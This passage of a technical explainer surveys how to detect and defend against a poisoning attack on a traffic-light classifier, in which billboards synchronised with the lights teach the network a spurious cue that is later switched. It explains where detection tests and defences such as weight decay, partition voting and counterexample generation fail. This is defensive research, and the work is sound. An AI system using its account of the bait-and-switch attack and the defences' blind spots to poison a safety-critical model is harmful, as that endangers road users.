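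On NICO++, the collection of objects in different surroundings, the method searched for pictures with the background linked to each class. Between 72.9% and 74.0% of its top ten results had that background, compared with 60.0% to 66.7% for the best earlier method. The new method did not need to train a classifier on the suspect data.

The method might still miss a few billboards because it averages a concept's strength over all images of a class, and three billboards would put a cat in only about 8% of the images of red lights. Roads and buildings would appear in nearly all of them and be more likely to exceed the threshold. If all 37 lights had billboards, a developer could compare the lists for the three colours and notice that the cat appears under only one. Choi and Lim also report weaker localisation of small objects, which could matter for a distant screen.

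### Removing or swapping a suspected cue

A leak in the images does not prove that the trained network uses it. Once the developer suspects a billboard, the most direct test is to change the billboard, keep the lamp the same and see whether the network's output changes.

Patel and colleagues tested the cue by swapping the animals in their simulator. Park and colleagues' conflict tests work the same way with textures. Both groups already knew the cue because they had planted it. A developer with real recordings could edit a different picture onto the recorded screen or, with the owner's cooperation, change the real display and drive past again.

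Removing the billboard is simpler, but it can miss a classifier's strong dependence on it. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the billboard is four times as strong as the light and appears in every training image. After long training, the correct class scores 1 on an ordinary image, with 1/17 of that score coming from the light and 16/17 from the billboard. The table shows what each test would find.

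| Test image | Score for the correct class | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard unchanged | 1 | Right |
| Billboard removed | 1/17 | Right |
| Billboard swapped | −15/17 | Wrong |

The fall in the confidence score during the removal test shows that the network does not read the light, although a developer who counted only right and wrong answers would conclude that it does. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) measures this kind of change by using an image generator to remove a suspected cue, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, while leaving the features of the disease unchanged. If the classifier's confidence changes a lot, it has learned the shortcut.

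Covering the billboard with a grey rectangle is a cruder alternative, and the rectangle can itself cause errors. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, give examples in which a convolutional network classified a partly covered corgi as a doormat and a partly covered panda as a football. The developer should therefore also cover an equally large piece of wall in the same images as a control. A second control is to test a network that has never trained on the billboards. If both networks react equally to the covered billboard, the rectangle itself is probably the cause.

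### Holding out junctions and periods

Developers often test a network on images from places or times that they left out of training, which can show that it has memorised particular streets. The 2025 review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* recommends separating training and test data by place, time and features.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* shows how much scores can depend on testing in places that also appear in the training data. The task was to map the road from a car's sensor data. In the widely used nuScenes dataset, 85.5% of test samples came from within five metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in another dataset, Argoverse 2. Dividing the data by location reduced these figures to 1.1% and zero. Some methods then lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and falsely detected map features. Networks had done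 well on the old tests largely by recognising streets they had already seen.

Testing on held-out junctions does not expose the cue if it is present there too. Suppose all 37 lights have billboards with the same pairing and the developer trains on 30 of them. At the other seven, a cat still appears when the light is red, so a network that relies on the cat gives the right answer. Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests this would happen, since their networks also followed the animals at lights that had no billboard during training. Choi and Lim make the general point that tests based on a model's failures cannot find a bias if the test set has no examples that contradict it.

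With only three billboards, the result depends on which junctions the developer holds out. If the developer picks seven of the 37 at random, there is about a 52% chance that none of them has a billboard, and the network may then do well by using the lamps. If the seven do include a billboard, it still shows the pairing from training, which helps the network, so the developer sees no sign of a problem in either case.

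Holding out a period of the recording has the same weakness if the display was synchronised throughout. Images from before the display was installed would be more useful, because they show the same junction and lamps without the cue. As with the removal test, good accuracy on these images would not rule out dependence on the cue.

A test in another town can wrongly suggest poisoning. The classifier from town A lost 34 points of accuracy in town B although nobody had poisoned it. The developer would have little reason to blame billboards for a fall in accuracy on unfamiliar streets unless a network trained on clean data from the same town as the classifier did much better there.

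### Finding the regions that influence the network

If nobody suspects the billboard, the developer can try to find out which parts of the image affect the network's answers. Kang and colleagues have a method for vision transformers, which they used on a model that divides each image into 196 patches. Because a transformer can accept a shorter list of patches, they could delete a patch instead of painting over it.

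For patch k, they calculated its influence as

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without that patch. They then divided the largest influence outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the object.

Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same architecture but different training methods on photographs from ImageNet. For images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE first learned from images without labels. The method also found photographs in which a watermark had more influence than the object. Deleting the 20 patches the method ranked highest lowered the label-trained model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11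 for patches chosen by Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps. This suggests that the ranking identifies patches the model uses. Kang and colleagues did not check their ratios against images with known spurious cues.

To apply this to traffic lights, the developer would draw the box around the light and look for influential patches outside it. This would probably raise false alarms, because small objects often have high ratios even without an attacker, as the model uses the surroundings to identify them. Among images that at least one model got wrong, "traffic light" was one of DINO's ten worst classes, with an average ratio of 4.03. The test could also miss a large billboard. Deleting one patch leaves most of the cat in view, so no single patch may seem important even if the billboard as a whole determines the answer. Deleting groups of patches would be a better test.

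Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for suspicious concepts instead of regions. They train a second network to imitate part of a vision transformer's calculations with a limited set of concepts, and read from its weights how strongly each concept affects others. This gives them a map of the model's concepts, which they call a concept circuit. The automatic search has two steps:

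1. Find a concept that strongly supports the class.
2. List the concepts that have a strong effect on it but rarely appear with it in reference images of the class.

For a model trained on ImageNet, the search found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, matching earlier findings. The circuits also seem to capture concepts the models use. When Chen and colleagues disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes, the average accuracy of CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions, fell from 60% to 22%. Disabling random concepts did not lower accuracy.

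In a separate test on Waterbirds, researchers disabled concepts that appeared in the circuit for only one kind of background. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. This test used groups of images with known backgrounds, so it is weaker evidence that the method can find a cue nobody suspects.

Whether the search could find a billboard would depend on the reference images. In pictures of red lights from other cities, cats would be rare, so a strong link from "cat" to "red" would stand out. If the reference images came from town B and all its lights had billboards, the cat would appear with every red light. The method would then classify the cat as a causal concept, because it is influential and common. People also have to work out what each concept represents.

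### Can an explanation map reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested common explanation methods on networks with known shortcuts. They trained the networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

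Heat maps could confirm a visible cue when the tester already knew what to look for. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright spot on an object is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on that object. Heat maps of images without the tag did not reliably reveal the problem, and the methods worked poorly on the blurred background.

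The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been told about possible spurious cues gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been told, only users of a method that tests named concepts rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

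*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score explanation methods on this task and argues more optimistically that some of them may detect unknown cues.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging the maps across a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in only some images, such as three billboards. They grouped the maps of individual images by similarity and found different shortcut patterns within the same dataset. However, their method compares the suspect network with one that predicts the suspected attribute, so the developer must already have labels for that attribute.

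Explanation methods could also help after an accident or a near miss. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back to regions of the training images that influenced it. The paper tests this on a network that has learned a shortcut from a patch planted in its training data and tends to classify ships as dogs when the patch is added to their pictures. A developer could apply the method to an image in which the car misread a traffic light. If it highlighted billboards in the training images, a swap test could check whether they had caused the mistake.

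## How can training and operation be made less vulnerable?

A developer who has identified the billboard as a cue can cover it, or retrain the network on images in which the billboard does not match the traffic light. Other measures work even if nobody suspects a billboard, but they are less precise and often reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The evidence comes from other datasets, so applying it to traffic lights is an inference.

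### Cropping the image

The simplest precaution is to train and run the classifier on a close crop around the traffic light, which keeps most billboards out of its input. Some existing systems do this.

However, the classifier also loses useful parts of the scene, such as other cars, whose movement can reveal the colour when the lamp is hard to see. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, observed a mild form of this problem when they made an ImageNet network rely less on backgrounds. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, because the backgrounds had helped to identify the objects.

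### Limiting the influence of one place

Three billboards appeared in about 3,000 images but at only three junctions, so limiting the influence of each junction constrains the attacker more than limiting the influence of each image. A developer could cap the number of images from any one junction to stop a billboard at a busy junction from dominating the dataset, but a cap would have made little difference in the simulation, where the lights supplied similar numbers of images.

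Voting among classifiers sets a firmer limit on the effect of poisoned images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a certified defence that divides the training images among many classifiers and takes a vote. A fixed calculation on each image decides which classifier trains on it. If poison moves one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two, so the result is safe if the lead is more than twice the number of affected classifiers. The paper's tests included a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

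Dividing the data by image would spread images of the billboards over many classifiers. A developer could instead keep all images of a junction together, though this variant is only a proposal. Suppose the 37 lights are split into 12 groups of about three, and one classifier is trained on each group and gets one vote. Billboards at three lights then affect at most three classifiers. If ten of the 12 would have been right without the poison, the vote changes from 10–2 to 7–5 at worst, and the answer stays right. With billboards at 18 lights, ten or eleven groups would typically contain one, and the guarantee would be lost.

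*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to attacks that also add a trigger when the classifier is in use, provided the trigger does not fool a classifier trained on clean data. The billboards appear to meet this condition, since they did not noticeably harm the network fine-tuned on clean data.

Voting has drawbacks too. Each classifier would train on only about 3,100 images from three junctions, which would probably lower its accuracy. If one junction had an unusual but valid signal layout, only one classifier would have trained on it, and the other 11 could outvote it. A filter that discards unusual images would remove such scenes from the training data altogether.

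Differential privacy is another way to limit influence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that one person's data has little effect on the resulting classifier, but Yang and colleagues warn that the noise can reduce accuracy significantly. The guarantee also weakens as the attacker controls more data. If one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, then k images can change it by at most e^(kε). For ε = 0.1, that limit is 1.35 for three images and e³⁰⁰ for 3,000, which is no protection. The guarantee would have to cover whole junctions, and hiding the influence of one junction among 37 would take a lot of noise.

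### Weight decay and input noise

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies for rare cues. Weight decay penalises large weights in the training loss, and input noise adds random variation to the training images. In their main test, they added a small pattern to between one and 100 clothing pictures of one class and trained five networks for each number of altered pictures. At well-chosen strengths, both methods reduced the spurious score and improved accuracy on test images with the pattern, with little loss on ordinary images, but neither removed the effect completely. They report similar results for handwritten digits and small photographs.

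Their linear model helps to explain why the effect shrinks without disappearing. As before, γ is the fraction of one class that contains the cue, and I and V are the squared strength and the variance of the core feature. Let B be the squared strength of the cue and σ² the ordinary variance in its direction. Solving the model for small γ with a weight-decay penalty λ shows that the cue adds approximately

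(V + λ)/(V + λ + I) × γB/(2(σ² + λ) + γB)

to the score, while the core feature contributes about I/(V + λ + I). The table uses made-up values: I = 4, V = 1, B = 1, σ² = 0.01 and γ = 8%.

| Penalty λ | Cue's contribution | Core feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The penalty reduces the cue's contribution much more than the core feature's because the cue appears in few images. Adding input noise of variance λ gives the same weights in a linear model. But the penalty affects all rare features, so it could also stop a network from learning a genuine signal design used at only a few junctions.

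Weight decay gives much less protection when every image contains the cue. In the earlier two-feature example, where the light has strength a and the cue has strength b, a model trained with squared loss and weight decay gives a conflict image the score

(a² − b²)/(a² + b² + λ)

If the cue is stronger than the light, as it would be in a fully poisoned town, this is negative for every λ, so the model still gets the answer wrong.

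Yang and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, but it could not reduce the cue's effect without lowering test accuracy. This is probably because clipping usually shortens a step without changing its direction, so it also slows the learning of core features. Two methods for removing the influence of particular images after training were also ineffective.

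### Covering the cue or balancing the groups

Once the developer suspects the billboard, the most direct remedy is to cover it in every image and retrain the network. The cover has to look the same for all three colours, or it will become a new cue.

Covering the billboard while the car is driving might help even without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the type of bird. On ordinary test images, its accuracy was 38.4% for the combination of bird and background it recognised least well. With a plain grey background, this rose to 94%. The network could recognise the birds but had relied too heavily on the backgrounds. However, it had been pretrained on ImageNet, and Park and colleagues found that training with a perfectly predictive texture can damage object recognition even when the texture is absent.

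Another approach is to make the cue uninformative about the label. The developer sorts the images into groups by label and cue, then gives the groups equal influence. The easiest way is to cut every group to the size of the smallest. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images but only 56 in its smallest group, so this leaves 224 images and discards 95% of the data.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the images. It measures the loss for each group separately and gives groups with high losses more weight in later training steps. It needs strong regularisation, such as weight decay, because a network can memorise the few images in a small group without learning the core feature.

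### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which changes only how the network uses the features it has already learned:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common, preferably images that the network has not trained on.
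4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

In a balanced set of traffic-light images, a cat would appear with green as often as with red, so relying on the cat would not help the network. The table compares the methods on Waterbirds and on a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, only 1% of which show blond men. The average columns weight each group by its share of the training data.

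| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The improvement also lowers average accuracy by about two to five points, because the networks can no longer use a correlation that holds for most images.

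A new last layer can help only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. One test of this used images with an easy digit above a harder picture, and the digit matched the label in every training image. The trained networks scored 0% in the worst group. When the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer trained on balanced images restored high accuracy. This worked less well when the picture was a car or truck. The traffic-light network had learned to read lamps in town A before it encountered a billboard, so it is a fairly promising candidate for this method.

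In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Why images that contradict the cue may be missing

Accidental cues usually have exceptions, such as a waterbird photographed on land, whereas a display synchronised with a traffic light can have none. Three pictures and three colours can form nine combinations, but only three appear during the bait stage. The other six do not appear until the switch stage.

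Discarding every image that contains a billboard works only if some lights have no billboard near them. Older recordings or images from another town can show lamps without animals, but they include no examples where the animal doesn't match the lamp.

The developer can create the missing combinations by editing a randomly chosen animal onto the screen in each recorded image. Each animal would then appear equally often with every colour, so the animals would no longer predict the label. Nobody appears to have tested this on billboards, and the edits might leave visible traces that a network could learn instead.

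### Generating counterexamples automatically

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed a method that does not require the developer to name the cue. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.) For a network that recognises smiles, it works like this:

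1. An image generator alters a picture of a person who is not smiling until the network answers "smiling".
2. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, judges whether the person really is smiling now.
3. If not, the network has responded to something else, such as a watermark. The altered picture joins the training data with its original label, "not smiling".
4. The developer retrains the network and can repeat the process.

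The study used five datasets. Four had 1,000 images each, with a cue that matched the label 98% of the time. The fifth contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size was naturally correlated with their stage of growth. The researchers measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy over the four combinations of two labels and two cue values. The cue conflicts with the label in two of these combinations, so a network that follows the cue completely scores 50%.

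Average group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on artificial images of squares, where background brightness was the cue, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles. The method did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining on all five datasets. It also remained effective on the two datasets that the researchers tested with no exceptions to the cue in the training data. Last-layer retraining cannot be used without such exceptions.

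This is the most encouraging result for a fully poisoned town, but the method needs a teacher that can give the right answer. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which the developer of the traffic-light classifier might not have. A human teacher also improved the network in a test on the squares with a weaker cue. When the teacher's answers were random, accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement depended on the teacher's judgements, not just on having more images.

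For traffic lights, a person could easily judge whether a nearby lamp had changed colour, but not always a distant one. A classifier trained on close crops might serve as the teacher instead of a person. The choice of image generator also affects the results. On the squares, one alternative generator reached 88.1% and two others gave no improvement. On images of tumour tissue, two of the three alternatives lowered the network's accuracy.

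### How well do the methods work with only a few exceptions?

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared the methods when few images contradict the cue. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training images, including eight from each rare group, and two more from each rare group for choosing settings. The networks were ResNet18s, like the traffic-light classifier, but started from random weights.

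They also tested two methods that estimate how a cue changes the network's internal representation by comparing images of the same class with and without the cue. P-ClArC removes the component that corresponds to this change from every image's representation. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that component. The table gives average group accuracy for six of the nine dataset versions. In the "one-sided" version, the cue has only one rare group instead of two.

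| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiles, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours, hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
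| Tumours, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Training with counterexamples gave the best result on six of the nine versions but no improvement on the one-sided tumour images, and the researchers could not find out why. A method with good average accuracy can also do badly on one group of images. On the ordinary tumour images, accuracy in the worst group was 45.9% after training with counterexamples, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. For a car, poor accuracy on a single combination of lamp and billboard could matter more than the average.

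Last-layer retraining did poorly with few exceptions. Its balanced sets usually held only 32 images, and the networks had already trained on these and classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. It gained ten points on the follicles, where it had 372 images and more errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender's comparison put this method at a disadvantage by giving it no held-out images, and favoured the counterexample method, whose teacher had trained on balanced data.

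The study is not an independent replication, because both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and the counterexample scores on the five shared dataset versions are identical in the two papers. Other scores changed, including that of last-layer retraining on the follicles, which rose from 73.3% in 2025 to 82.7% in 2026.

All the methods except counterexamples require labels showing which images contain the cue. When the researchers tried to find the groups automatically from heat maps, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Images containing a known billboard would be much easier to label. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC may suit a partly poisoned town particularly well, because they require images of one colour with and without its animal, but none with a mismatched animal.

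### Checking the camera against other sources

A car can also check its reading of a light against information that the billboard does not affect. Three possible sources are:

- **Signal broadcasts.** Where a junction transmits the state of its lights by radio, the car can compare the message with the camera's answer. This works only at equipped junctions, and the messages need protection against forgery.
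- **Other vehicles in the same lanes.** *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* gives some evidence for this check, since its system could still estimate the colour of a light hidden by glare. It fails on an empty road. It could also fail if the other cars use the same poisoned classifier and make the same mistake.
- **Cross traffic.** A steady flow of vehicles across the junction suggests that the car's own light is red. This is a proposal, and it would need to allow for turning vehicles and drivers who run red lights.

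As far as the published research shows, no one has tested these checks against synchronised billboards. A second camera model is useful only if it could not have learned the same cue, so a classifier that receives a close crop would be a better check than another whole-scene network trained on the same streets.

When two sources disagree, the car could treat the light as red if either indicates red. In the simulated attack, a network that followed the switched pictures would read red as yellow, and a correct second source would catch the error. The drawback is that a false red from either source can cause an unnecessary stop, which may surprise drivers behind.

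An operator with many cars could also count disagreements at each junction. Suppose the camera and the second source normally disagree on 5% of passes, and an attack raises this to 25%. Investigating every junction with at least seven disagreements in 40 independent passes would detect about 90% of attacked junctions and wrongly flag about 0.3% of the others. With 37 unaffected junctions, that is roughly one false alarm in every eight rounds of 40 passes.

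These rates are invented for illustration. A real rise could also come from roadworks, a faulty lamp or an outdated map. A simultaneous rise at several junctions with similar displays would be more suspicious. Monitoring cannot protect the first cars to pass after the switch, but the developer could label those cars' recordings correctly and use them to retrain the last layer.
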